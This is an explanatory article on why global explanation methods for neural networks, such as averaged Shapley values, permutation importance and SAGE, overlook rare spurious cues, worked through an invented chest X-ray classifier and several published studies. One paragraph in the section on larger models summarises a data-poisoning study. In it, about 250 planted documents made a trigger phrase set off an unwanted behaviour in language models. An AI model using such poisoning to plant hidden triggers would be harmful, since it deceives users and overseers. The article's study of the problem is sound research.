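# Global explanations of neural networks and why they miss rare signals

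## What a global explanation is and what makes a signal rare

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a row of measurements, into an output using numerical settings (parameters) that are adjusted during training on examples. There are often millions of parameters, and nobody can tell how a network behaves by reading them. Explanation methods try to describe that behaviour in a form people can understand. A local explanation describes why the network gave its output for one input. A global explanation describes how the network behaves over a whole dataset, or over the distribution that the data come from. It might rank the input features by importance or list the concepts that the network uses. Global explanations are attractive mostly because they are short. Hospital staff can read a one-page summary but not 10,000 separate explanations.

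Many local and global explanations start from attribution scores, which measure how much one feature moved the output for one input. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) formalize the difference between the two kinds of explanation in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. For an input x with q features, a local method returns a list e(x) = (e₁(x), …, e_q(x)) that changes with the input. A global method returns one list e = (e₁, …, e_q) for the whole model. In a network that predicts how critical care patients will fare, a local method gives age a different score for each patient, while a global method gives age a single importance.

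"Local" and "global" are relative terms. *What is Interpretability?* defines one explanation as local relative to another if the things it explains are a subset of the things the other explains. An account of how a network treats patients over eighty is global relative to an account of one such patient, and local relative to an account of all patients.

The Shapley value is an attribution score from game theory. The method reveals the features' values to the model one at a time, credits each feature with the resulting change in output, and averages each feature's credit over all possible orders. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a toy "sickness score". The score rises by 2 for a fever, by 2 for a cough, and by a further 6 if the patient has both, so a patient with both scores 10 and a healthy person scores 0. If the fever is revealed first,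 it earns 2 and the cough then earns 8. If the cough is revealed first, the amounts swap. Each symptom therefore averages 5, and together they account for the full 10. A headache, which doesn't affect the score, gets 0. Lundberg and colleagues also asked 33 people to divide the credit in twelve similar cases, and the consensus matched the Shapley values every time.

An attribution score describes the model, but is easily misread as describing the world. Haufe and colleagues give a simple example in which Y is the quantity to predict, X₂ is noise unrelated to Y, and X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model adds X₁ and X₂, which cancels the noise and recovers Y exactly. X₂ therefore gets the same weight as X₁, although it has no association with Y. Similarly, a high score for a mark on an X-ray is evidence that the mark changes the output when the rest of the image stays the same, but is not by itself evidence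 that the mark is associated with the disease.

### The main kinds of global explanation

Averaged feature importance ranks features by their average attribution score over many inputs. A stand-in model is a simpler, readable model, such as a decision tree or a set of if-then rules, that researchers train to imitate the network. Concept-based explanations represent a concept, which is a property people can name, such as stripes or a watermark, as a direction or unit inside the network and measure how much the output responds to it. To build a learned feature dictionary, a second network breaks the first one's internal activity into a long list of recurring patterns, which people or another model then label. Grouped explanations sort inputs by the similarity of their local explanations, so that each group reveals a decision strategy, which is a pattern of feature or concept use that the network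 applies to those inputs.

Grouped explanations fall between local and global ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes one such method, which clusters heatmaps of attribution scores, as a combination of the two. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues built another in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) because they thought most global attributions reduce a network's decisions to a single set of features. Their method returns several sets and reports the share of inputs that each one fits best.

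Any global explanation depends on the inputs used to compute it, and usually on a limit to its length. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) defines a global explanation as the set of at most k features whose values leave the model's behaviour most consistent for a given distribution of inputs. In practice, people rarely have the distribution, so they compute the explanation from a finite set of inputs, called the evaluation sample.

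### Spurious cues and Clever Hans

A spurious cue is a property of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but does not cause it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) traces such cues to two origins. Some come from the world. For example, waterbirds appear more often against water, so a network meant to recognise the bird can rely on the background instead. Others come from the way people collected the data, as when a photographer's signature happens to appear on all the waterbird photographs in a collection and none of the landbird photographs. Either kind of cue becomes a shortcut once a model uses it to decide.

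This is also called Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. Close examination showed that Hans was reading slight changes in the questioner's face and could not answer without them.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example that later papers often cite. About a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard image collection, carry a source tag in a corner, and one classifier trained on the collection relied on that tag. Cutting the tag out lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". This classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design, not a neural network. The neural network in the same study relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly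 changed its output. However, it had a Clever Hans strategy of its own that a manual inspection of its heatmaps had missed. It recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding added at the image borders to make the pictures square.

### An invented X-ray classifier

A hypothetical network reads chest X-rays and estimates the probability of a disease. Its users compute a global explanation from an evaluation sample of 10,000 images. In 10 of those images, a scanner has printed a small tag, and the tag raises the network's log-odds of disease by 5.

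The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Adding 5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e⁵, about 148, which raises a probability of 1% to 60% and a probability of 5% to 89%. If the network reports "disease" from 50% upwards, the tag changes the answer to "disease" for every image that would otherwise have scored between about 0.7% and 50%.

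This set-up is invented, but similar cases have occurred in hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of images had a pneumonia label, and from the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. The hospital itself was therefore a strong cue. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random image with pneumonia ranks above a random image without it (0.5 is guessing). Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third source in Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise because that set had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the drop is larger than chance would readily produce.

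### Rare, weak and localised

People who call a signal "subtle" or "small" may be referring to its prevalence, its effect size or its localisation. Prevalence is the fraction of inputs in a given dataset that contain the cue, which is 0.1% for the scanner tag. Effect size is how far the cue moves the model's output when it is present, which is 5 for the tag. A localised cue occupies few pixels, tokens or internal units, however many inputs contain it. From here on, a rare cue means one with low prevalence in the data examined, whatever its effect size.

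The scanner tag is rare but has a strong effect. Lundberg and colleagues found a real signal of this kind in a model that predicted deaths among 14,407 Americans, though the model was made of decision trees and was not a neural network. Blood protein had low overall importance, but a high level greatly raised the predicted risk for some people. The researchers point out that a single importance number "conflates" the size of an effect with its prevalence.

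Now suppose there is a common but weak cue: half of the 10,000 X-rays come from a machine whose pictures are slightly brighter, and the brightness adds 0.01 to the log-odds. This raises a patient's predicted probability from 5% to 5.05%, and the answer can change only for patients who were already at the threshold. But summed over the sample, the brightness moves the output by 50 (5,000 times 0.01), the same total as the tag (10 times 5).

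A cue can also be localised but common. Radiology technicians place a small metal token on the patient to mark left and right, and it appears in the corner of the image. Zech and colleagues found that these tokens often differed by hospital, and that a network trained to identify the hospital relied heavily on them. A method that handles small objects badly could overlook such a token because of its size, even though it appears in many images. Other cues to the hospital were spread across the image. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

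Whether a signal counts as rare depends on which images are in the evaluation sample. The source tag appears in a fifth of the horse photographs, but horses are only one of 20 classes among 9,963 images, so the tag's share of the whole collection is far smaller. How often a cue occurs with a class is also a separate measurement from how heavily the network weighs it. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes a search for spurious cues that flags concepts that seldom occur with a class but have a high weight in the network's route to it.

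### When reliance on a cue matters

A network can rely on a spurious cue without much harm. The harm depends on how often the cue appears in deployment, how often it changes the output there, and how serious an error would be.

None of these is a property of the evaluation sample. Suppose a new hospital buys the X-ray network, its scanners print the tag on 30% of images, and four in five of those images fall in the range where the tag flips the answer. The tag then changes the result for 240 of every 1,000 patients. At the old prevalence of 0.1%, it would have changed about one. Such a shift could easily happen. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer than the wards did, and its images carried distinctive text. These images made up about 7% of the portable scans that Zech and colleagues could trace to a department. If a network were installed only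 in the emergency department, nearly every image it received would carry that text.

For predictions scored by squared error, *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) has an exact account of the damage. Let h be the model's prediction, y the truth, and g the prediction averaged over the spurious feature while the rest of the input stays fixed. Then

E[(h − y)²] = E[(g − y)²] + E[(h − g)²],

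where E stands for the average over inputs in deployment. The last term is the error that the reliance adds. If a cue shifts the prediction by a fixed amount d whenever it is present, and it appears in a fraction p of inputs independently of everything else, that term equals p(1 − p)d². Going from p = 0.001 to p = 0.3 makes it about 210 times as large, with no change to the network. The equation requires the cue to add nothing, in deployment, to what the rest of the input already tells about the truth. Real cues may keep some of their value, and then the damage is smaller.

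People can estimate from labelled data how often a cue changes the model's answer. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, measures how often the model predicts the label associated with a cue when the cue is present but the true label is different. It compares this with how often the model predicts that label when the cue is absent. In the X-ray case, the first measurement requires tagged images from healthy patients, and a sample with 10 tagged images may contain hardly any.

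A signal can also move a network's output without changing its answer. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, trained networks to tell horses from zebras, with watermarks on some of the zebra images. When a quarter of the training zebras had watermarks, the watermark already ranked between second and third of twelve image parts by attribution. Yet adding it to all the zebras in the test set changed accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. With more watermarks in training, the change grew to 50 points, when the network classified every watermarked image as a zebra and every other image as a horse.

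The harm an error does depends on who it affects. Zech and colleagues discuss pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. Many training images labelled pneumothorax therefore show a tube, and a network could learn to detect the tube and ignore the lung. In an emergency department, it might then miss the condition in patients who have no tube yet and still need treatment.

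### The claim to be tested

Hinns and Martens write that global methods "frequently fail to capture nuanced or sporadic signals", such as infrequent reliance on a shortcut. They make this claim in their introduction to motivate their own method, and their experiments do not test global methods. For the X-ray network, the claim means that a global explanation computed from the 10,000 images will leave out the scanner tag, even though the tag can decide the result for a patient whose image bears it. This could happen in four ways. Averaging over the whole sample could shrink the tag's effect to almost nothing. A list of limited length could have no room for the tag. A method that relies on named concepts could miss it because nobody named it. Or the evaluation sample could contain no tagged images.

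## How few examples a network needs to learn a spurious cue

Rare cues are a problem for global explanations only if networks learn them. The invented X-ray example assumes that the network responds strongly to the scanner tag. A real network might see ten tagged images among thousands during training and never learn to use the tag, in which case a global explanation that left it out would be right.

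Many rare properties match a label purely by chance. A property that occurs in only one training image correlates perfectly with that image's label. If a tag appears on three random images from two equally common classes, the probability that all three have the same label is one in four. For a tag on 100 random images, the probability is practically zero. But a network can classify almost all its training images without using a rare cue, so it isn't obvious that it would learn one.

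### Adding patterns to a few training images

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested this on three standard collections of small images, each with ten classes: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles). The first two have 60,000 training images each and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. They chose a target class, such as the digit zero, and added a fixed pattern to between 0 and 5,000 of its training images (up to 1,000 for CIFAR-10). For each setting, they trained five networks that differed only in their random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training.

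The researchers used seven patterns. Three were small marks of increasing strength, and three were random noise over the whole image, also of increasing strength. The researchers generated each noise pattern once and reused it in every image altered with that pattern. The last pattern resembled the digit one, to test whether a network would learn a cue that overlaps with a real feature of another class, and the network did learn it.

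To measure reliance on a pattern, Yang and colleagues defined a spurious score. Let f(x) be the probability that the network gives the target class for a test image x, and let x′ be the same image with the pattern added. The spurious score is the fraction of test images for which

f(x′) − f(x) > ε.

The researchers set the threshold ε to one divided by the number of classes, or 0.1 here, so the score counts the images on which the pattern raises the target class's probability by more than ten percentage points. Because they add the pattern to every test image, the score depends on the cue's effect size and not on its prevalence. They can only do this for a pattern they already know about.

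With the strongest noise pattern, the score was significantly higher with three altered images than with none in all six combinations of image collection and target class. In some cases, one altered image was enough to raise it significantly. Three images in 60,000 is 0.005%.

Weaker patterns needed more examples. Yang and colleagues measured a pattern's strength by how far it moved an image's pixel values, and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.98 between strength and average spurious score. They also suggest that networks learn spread-out patterns more easily than concentrated ones. But their noise patterns were mostly much stronger than their small marks (on CIFAR-10, even the weakest noise was stronger than the strongest mark), so the comparison can't separate the effect of spread from that of strength.

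A fixed noise pattern is unlikely to occur by accident, so the researchers also tested natural cues. They used NICO++, a collection of 55,838 photographs labelled by object and setting, such as autumn, grass or dim light. In each trial, they removed one setting from the training data, then put back a few images of a single class in that setting, for example aeroplanes in autumn. They trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network pretrained on a large general collection, and counted how many autumn photographs of other objects it misclassified as aeroplanes. Adding ten images, under 0.02% of the collection, significantly increased these errors in five of nine trials. With grass or dim light as the setting, 100 images were enough in every trial.

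Yang and colleagues also cite a face classifier that Leino and Fredrikson reported on in 2020. Its training data included a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background, and the trained classifier gave "Tony Blair" a higher probability for any picture with a pink background.

### Why the test score gives no warning

Developers usually judge a network by its accuracy on test images that were not used in training. In these experiments, that accuracy changed little. Across all the networks and all numbers of altered images, it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% on the original test images for MNIST, between 85.9% and 90.3% for Fashion-MNIST, and between 87.6% and 89.3% for CIFAR-10.

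The researchers then added the pattern to every test image outside the target class. The strongest patterns lowered accuracy even in networks trained without them, because heavy noise hides part of the picture, so only a drop below that baseline is evidence of learning. Accuracy began to fall below the baseline once training had included roughly 10 to 100 altered images, which is 0.02% to 0.2% of the data.

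The accuracy on original images could hardly have revealed the problem, since none of those images contained the pattern. It would have dropped only if learning the pattern had made the network worse at classifying ordinary images. A hospital's test set would more likely come from the same source as its training set and contain a few tagged X-rays, but relying on a cue can't lower accuracy by more than the fraction of test images that contain it. If the tag appears in 10 of 10,000 test images, getting all ten wrong lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the sampling error of about 0.3 points for a network with 90% accuracy. And since the tag is still correlated with the disease in data from the same source, relying on it would probably raise accuracy slightly.

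Average accuracy can hide a network's reliance on even a common cue if few test images expose it. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, trained image networks to recognise skin cancer. In their training data, 47% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones showed a coloured calibration patch. They pasted the patch onto malignant test images, which made up about 11% of the test set. A ResNet-18 classified 84% of the whole test set correctly, but only 37% of the malignant images with a patch. The patch accounts for only part of this weakness, because the network's accuracy on malignant images without a patch was only 57%. Le and colleagues had to know about the patch and sort the test images by it to see this difference. If a cue is rare, a natural test set may contain almost no images with it.

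Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in probability that leave the network's answer the same. This is probably why Yang and colleagues saw the spurious score rise after one to three altered images, while accuracy on patterned images changed only after 10 to 100. In some settings accuracy stayed level for even longer. Yet the pattern had still affected the network, because a separate program that used the network's outputs to guess whether an image had been in the training data was more successful on the altered images than on the rest.

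### A linear model of the steep rise

Yang and colleagues worked out a simple case by hand to understand why so few examples can have an effect. There are two classes, −1 and +1. Each example has genuine features, which centre on −v for one class and +v for the other, and separate cue features, which normally centre on zero. The genuine features have variance σ_v² and the cue features have variance σ_c². The cue is present in a fraction γ of the +1 examples, where it adds a fixed vector c to the cue features. Linear regression predicts the class as a weighted sum of all the features.

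Let D be the amount by which adding the cue raises the prediction. When γ is small, the researchers' equations without regularisation reduce to approximately

D ≈ K · u/(1 + u), with u = γR/2,

where R = ‖c‖²/σ_c² is the cue's signal-to-noise ratio and K = σ_v²/(σ_v² + ‖v‖²) is a ceiling. (The published theorem has ‖c‖² in two terms where its own derivation gives ‖v‖². The formula here follows the derivation.)

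D rises steeply from zero and then levels off, and R determines how soon it levels off. With R = 2,000, D reaches half its ceiling when one in a thousand +1 examples contains the cue, but with R = 10, about one in five must contain it. Yang and colleagues call the steep rise a "phase transition" at γ = 0, though the curve is smooth for any finite R.

If the cue features vary only when the cue is present, R is infinite and D jumps almost to its ceiling at any prevalence above zero. Real images can come close to this condition. The corner of a digit image is nearly always black, and so is the corner of many X-rays. The regression can put a large weight on a pixel that is zero in every image without the cue, because that weight doesn't change its predictions for those images.

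The ceiling K is higher when the genuine features are noisy. If those features already separate the classes almost perfectly, the cue has little error left to remove. By this reasoning, a rare tag should influence a hard diagnosis more than an easy one, but the experiments did not test this.

The formula also suggests remedies. Adding random noise to the training inputs lowers R, and so does weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Both reduced the spurious score in the researchers' neural networks, often with little loss of ordinary accuracy, but neither eliminated the cue's effect.

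Yang and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the linear analysis applies to neural networks. Hartley, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) provide some support for its account of noise in *Neural networks memorise personal information from one sample*. They trained small neural networks on points with three coordinates, where only the first two carried information about the class. When the third coordinate was zero for every point except one, 82.6% of 500 networks learned to respond to that one value. When the other points varied randomly along the third coordinate, the share fell to 41.4%.

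### Small marks and single images

The 2022 experiments were limited to images and used mostly small networks and mostly artificial patterns. Their most striking results also may not apply to the scanner tag, because they came from noise that covered the whole image and the tag is a small mark.

Yang and colleagues compared how several network designs responded to their strongest small mark. With fewer than 100 altered images, only fully connected networks learned it. In this older design, every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. A simple convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters, needed slightly more examples. On CIFAR-10, the larger convolutional designs, ResNets and VGG16, did not learn the mark from so few. Networks with more parameters were not necessarily more vulnerable, since VGG16, with 134 million, was slightly less affected than a ResNet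 with 270,000. The researchers guessed that networks which react to the loss of a few pixels would also react to a small mark. Their own test counts against this, because fully connected networks learned the mark from the fewest examples but were the least disturbed by missing pixels.

Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, tested whether a network can learn a cue from a single example. They put a five-by-five-pixel letter in the corner of one training image and later added it to other images with the same label. As a control, they added random patches of the same size. The most affected of 100 MNIST networks gave the label an average probability of 50% with the letter and 44% with a random patch. In others the letter had no such effect, and the outcome changed with the random seed. Common ways to stop a network from memorising its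 training data did not prevent the effect. Randomly shifting or flipping the training images made it larger on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the network was trained on many versions of the marked image. Stopping training early did not help either, since the effect appeared near the start.

The follow-up by Hartley and colleagues used larger networks and more realistic images. In 46 of 100 runs, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 responded to a letter that appeared in only one training image. For chest X-rays, they printed the name "JOHN" on a single training image, and six of ten networks gave that image's label a higher probability when the name appeared on other X-rays. The average increases in probability were only 3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.7 for the X-rays.

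These results don't necessarily contradict Yang and colleagues' finding that ResNets ignored small marks, because the two groups measured different things. An average shift of three points would hardly register in a score that ignores any shift below ten. There are also two reasons to be cautious about the single-image results. First, the 2023 score has no random patch as a control, and a network may react slightly to a mark it has never seen, so some of the positive runs may not involve any learning. Second, the researchers in the X-ray experiment covered the same corner of all the other images with a black rectangle, and under the linear model a cue is easiest to learn in that condition.

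Ten tagged images in the training data could make an X-ray network rely on the tag strongly, slightly, or not at all. The experiments make a strong effect from so few examples plausible, but they don't show that it is typical, especially for a small mark and a modern image network.

### Larger models and lasting effects

Le and colleagues tested larger networks, including vision transformers, a newer design that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. One vision transformer, ViT-B/16, scored 83% on the whole skin-cancer test set and 16% on its worst group. This shows that newer designs rely on spurious cues too, but the cue was common in training, so the result does not replicate the work on rare cues.

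Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a few documents linking a particular phrase to an unwanted behaviour. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough for the phrase to trigger the behaviour, while 100 were not. Without the phrase, the models wrote normally. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

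The number of examples mattered far more than their share of the data. The linear model does not predict this, since it includes prevalence only as a fraction. If accidental cues behave the same way, a model trained on more data can learn cues of lower prevalence, which a sample of fixed size is less likely to contain. It is quite uncertain whether they do, because every document that Souly and colleagues planted paired the phrase with the same behaviour. A phrase that happens to accompany some topic in 250 web pages may be a much less consistent signal.

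Removing the examples afterwards may not remove what the network learned from them. Yang and colleagues took networks that had learned the strongest noise pattern, deleted the altered images from the training data, and continued training on the remaining images for as long as the original training had lasted. The spurious scores barely changed. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further training on ordinary text weakened the learned response, but slowly. A hospital that deleted its tagged X-rays could therefore still have a network that responds to the tag, and an explanation computed from the cleaned data would be based only on untagged images.

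## Feature importance averaged over a dataset

Suppose the X-ray network has learned to rely on the scanner tag, and the evaluation sample still contains the ten tagged images. The network's users would probably start by ranking features by average importance. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten machine-learning developers for *Summarize with Caution*, and all ten used such rankings, for example to check that a model relied on sensible features or to choose which features to examine closely. Some already knew that averaging understates rare features with a large influence.

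The arithmetic is easiest to follow if the network's inputs are named properties, such as "tag present", rather than pixels. Calculating the tag's rank then takes only a few lines.

### From scores for one image to a ranking

The usual ranking starts from the Shapley value of every feature for every image. Let x be an image with d features. Let v(S) be the network's expected output when the features in the set S have the values they have in x and the other features take random values from the data. The Shapley value of feature j is

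φⱼ(x) = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out j. This is the average over orders from the sickness-score example: the second bracket is the credit for revealing feature j after the features in S, and the first is the fraction of orders in which exactly those features come before j.

SHAP, the most popular software for computing Shapley values, then averages their absolute values over the n images in the sample:

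Iⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ |φⱼ(xᵢ)|.

It ignores the signs because positive and negative scores would otherwise cancel.

Now suppose that the network's log-odds are a sum of separate contributions, one from each feature, and that the features occur independently of one another. As Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) note in *ϕ-Table*, each Shapley value is then the feature's contribution minus its average contribution. A cue with weight w and prevalence p contributes wp on average. Its Shapley value is w(1 − p) in images with the cue and −wp in images without it, so for a positive weight the mean absolute value is

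p · w(1 − p) + (1 − p) · wp = 2wp(1 − p).

The tag has w = 5 and p = 0.001. It scores 4.995 in each tagged image and −0.005 in all the others, so its mean absolute value is about 0.01. By comparison, half of the X-rays are front views, and a front view adds 0.5 to the log-odds. This feature scores 0.25 or −0.25 in every image, so its mean absolute value is 0.25, 25 times the tag's. But a front view raises a probability of 5% only to 8%, while the tag raises it to 89%.

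To match the front view in this ranking, the tag would have to appear in about 257 of the 10,000 images, or have a weight of about 125. Any feature that appears in half the images outranks the tag if its weight is above 0.02, and a weight of 0.02 moves a probability only from 5% to 5.1%.

The tag still has an average score of 0.01, while a feature that the network ignores scores exactly 0. A careful reader of the full list might notice the difference in a model with a dozen features. But in a model with thousands, hundreds of weak, common features could rank above the tag, and most people would stop reading long before they reached it.

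### Scores based on prediction error

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model's predictions become when one feature's values no longer belong to the right inputs. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced it for random forests, which are models made of many decision trees. The software shuffles one column of the data, runs the model again, and records the increase in error. With squared error, Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, write it as

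I(Xⱼ) = E[(Y − f(X₍ⱼ₎))²] − E[(Y − f(X))²],

where Y is the true outcome, f is the model, and X₍ⱼ₎ is the input with an independent random value in place of feature j. They prove that for an additive model this equals twice the variance of the feature's contribution. The contribution of a binary cue has variance w²p(1 − p), so the importance is 2w²p(1 − p). The result requires the model's errors to be uncorrelated with the feature, as they are when the model has learned the true average outcome.

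If the outcome is on the same scale as the log-odds, the tag scores about 0.05 and the front view scores 0.125. Counting images gives the same score for the tag. Shuffling the tag column moves the tag from about ten images to about ten others. Each of these 20 predictions changes by 5, or 25 when squared, and 20 × 25 / 10,000 = 0.05.

Squaring the effects reduces the front view's lead over the tag from a factor of 25 to 2.5. Shuffling the front view affects 250 times as many images as shuffling the tag, but the tag's effect on each affected image is ten times as large, or 100 times when squared. The front view's score is therefore 250/10 = 25 times the tag's with absolute values and 250/100 = 2.5 times with squares. With squares, the tag would need to appear in only about 25 images to match the front view's score.

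Hospital labels are usually "disease" or "no disease" rather than numbers on the log-odds scale. Gregorutti and colleagues describe a variant for classifiers that squares the change in log-odds after shuffling. It equals 2w²p(1 − p) whatever the labels are, though they consider it less relevant to classification than a score based on actual errors. The ordinary version for classifiers measures the change in the error rate, so shuffling a feature affects the score only where it changes the predicted class. Shuffling the tag column affects about 20 images, so it can't change the error rate by more than about 0.2 percentage points, however large the tag's weight is, and the advantage from squaring is lost.

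SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) divides a model's predictive performance among its features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) introduced it in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. They first define a restricted model f_S, which predicts the average output of f given only the features in S. The value of the set S is the amount by which those features reduce the expected loss, compared with using no features at all:

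v_f(S) = E[ℓ(f_∅, Y)] − E[ℓ(f_S(X_S), Y)],

where ℓ is the loss, a measure of error such as the squared difference. The SAGE value of a feature comes from putting v_f into the Shapley formula. The values of all the features add up to the model's total improvement over always giving its average prediction.

Covert and colleagues also prove that a SAGE value is the average, over the data, of Shapley values for the loss on each input. Prevalence therefore affects it in much the same way. For a linear model with independent features and squared error, a formula from Johnsen, Strümke and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring feature importance with uncertainties in high-dimensional data*, gives the cue's value as

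2w · Cov(Y, C) − w²p(1 − p),

where C is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if not, and Cov(Y, C) is the covariance of the outcome with the cue. If the cue predicts the outcome as strongly as the model assumes, the covariance is wp(1 − p) and the SAGE value is w²p(1 − p). That is 0.025 for the tag and 0.0625 for the front view, half of their permutation scores.

Scores based on loss also depend on whether the cue is useful in the evaluation data, which matters when the cue is spurious. Suppose the X-rays come from a new hospital where the tag has nothing to do with the disease. The tag's permutation importance is then zero on average, because shuffling only moves the network's mistakes from some patients to others. Its SAGE value is −w²p(1 − p), the negative of the extra squared error that relying on the tag causes. With the tag on 30% of images, this would be −5.25, which is hard to overlook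 in the full list of scores. With the tag on 0.1% of images, it is only −0.025. A user who reads only the highest SAGE values would miss the tag in both cases.

Covert and colleagues used SAGE to find faults in data. When they changed the coding of one column in a bank-marketing dataset, for example by adding one to the month, that column's SAGE value dropped visibly. Each fault affected a whole column and was large enough to lower the model's accuracy, so the result is little evidence of whether SAGE would find a fault in ten rows.

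Estimation error can also hide a small score. SAGE requires random sampling, and Covert and colleagues suggest stopping once the largest standard error is below some fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If the network also gives a weight of about 3.2 to a feature that appears in half the images, that feature's SAGE value is about 2.5. Sampling could then stop when the largest standard error is about 0.025, which is as large as the tag's score.

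Correlated features make SAGE scores harder to interpret. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) includes two objections: SAGE can credit a feature the model doesn't use because it correlates with one the model does use, and it gives most features some importance, which makes the list unmanageable. Covert and colleagues acknowledge the first point and think this behavior is sometimes desirable. Suppose the scanner that prints the tag also leaves a thin border on the same ten images. Under SAGE's exact definition, the tag and the border split the tag's 0.025 equally, even if the network ignores the border. In practice, Covert and colleagues fill in missing features without regard to the known ones, which brings the scores closer to what the model does.

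### Other summaries of the same scores

The mean is only one way to summarise 10,000 Shapley values. Okeson and colleagues compared it with three others:

- The range is the highest score for a feature minus its lowest.
- The typical range is the 95th percentile minus the 5th, which excludes outliers.
- The top-three frequency is the share of inputs for which the feature has one of the three largest absolute scores.

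The permutation and SAGE figures for the two X-ray features assume that each feature predicts the outcome as strongly as the model implies.

| Summary | Tag (w = 5, p = 0.001) | Front view (w = 0.5, p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute Shapley value | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| SAGE value | 0.025 | 0.0625 |
| Range | 5 | 0.5 |
| Typical range | 0 | 0.5 |
| Top-three frequency | about 0.1% | up to 100% |

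Only the range ranks the tag first. For a binary cue in an additive model, the range equals the cue's weight however rare or common the cue is, as long as the sample contains at least one image with the cue and one without. The typical range is zero for the tag because both percentiles fall among the untagged images, and the same happens to any binary cue present in fewer than 5% of inputs. The tag's top-three frequency can hardly exceed its prevalence. The front view is in the top three for nearly every image if no more than two other features usually score above 0.25.

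Okeson and colleagues found similar differences in two real models. The first used 1994 US Census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean but second by range, because a few people had unusually high losses. The second model predicted the risk of death from health-survey data. Red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count had a large typical range, so the red cell count probably mattered for fewer people.

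The mean can also make a feature look more widely important than it is. In the census model, capital gain ranked third, with a mean of 0.73, but it was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week was in the top three for 34%, despite a lower mean of 0.43. Very large scores for some people had raised capital gain's mean. A strong effect in a fifth of the data can therefore still be clearly visible in the average, but the tag's effect is not visible because the tag is 200 times rarer.

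A single odd input can make the range large. In a model with thousands of features, many could have a large range because of a typing error or an unusual patient, so the tag would be one of many features to check. Computing the mean separately for each scanner would also raise the tag's score, but only if the hospital had recorded which scanner was used and someone had thought to group by it.

Okeson and colleagues interviewed seven of the ten developers a second time to test whether several rankings were more useful than one. Each developer first saw the usual ranking by mean, together with plots of the individual scores, and then all four rankings. Five of the seven looked for differences between the rankings, either to learn more about the model or to start debugging it. One noticed that capital gain and capital loss changed places and traced this to outliers. Another, looking into a feature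 from the top-three ranking, found patients with a recorded diastolic blood pressure below 20, an implausible reading that probably came from missing or mistyped values.

Three developers, including two of those five, looked for agreement among the four rankings. Two described keeping only the features that ranked highly in all four. This strategy would again remove the scanner tag, which ranks highly only by range.

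The extra rankings made the developers less sure of what the model had learned, as Okeson and colleagues had hoped. But the developers worried about the time it would take to compare the rankings, and one said that people in industry might skip the extra ones when short of time. The study was small, everyone saw the materials in the same order, and the notebooks explained what each ranking was good for. The researchers planted no rare cue, so the study shows how people use several rankings but not how often they would catch a cue like the tag.

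### Plotting every score

Lundberg and colleagues argue that plotting the individual scores can reveal rare, strong effects, such as the effect of blood protein in their mortality model. Their summary plot has a row for each feature and a dot for each person. A dot's horizontal position is the feature's Shapley value for that person, and dots pile up where many people have similar values. Many medical tests in that model had a dense cluster near zero and a long tail to the right of a few people with abnormal results. The rare effects always raised the predicted risk. Lundberg and colleagues suggest this is because an abnormal measurement can be a sign of many causes of early death but not of many causes of an unusually long life.

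A row for the scanner tag would have 9,990 dots at −0.005 and ten dots near 5. Anyone looking at that row would see that something was wrong and could open the ten images to find the tag.

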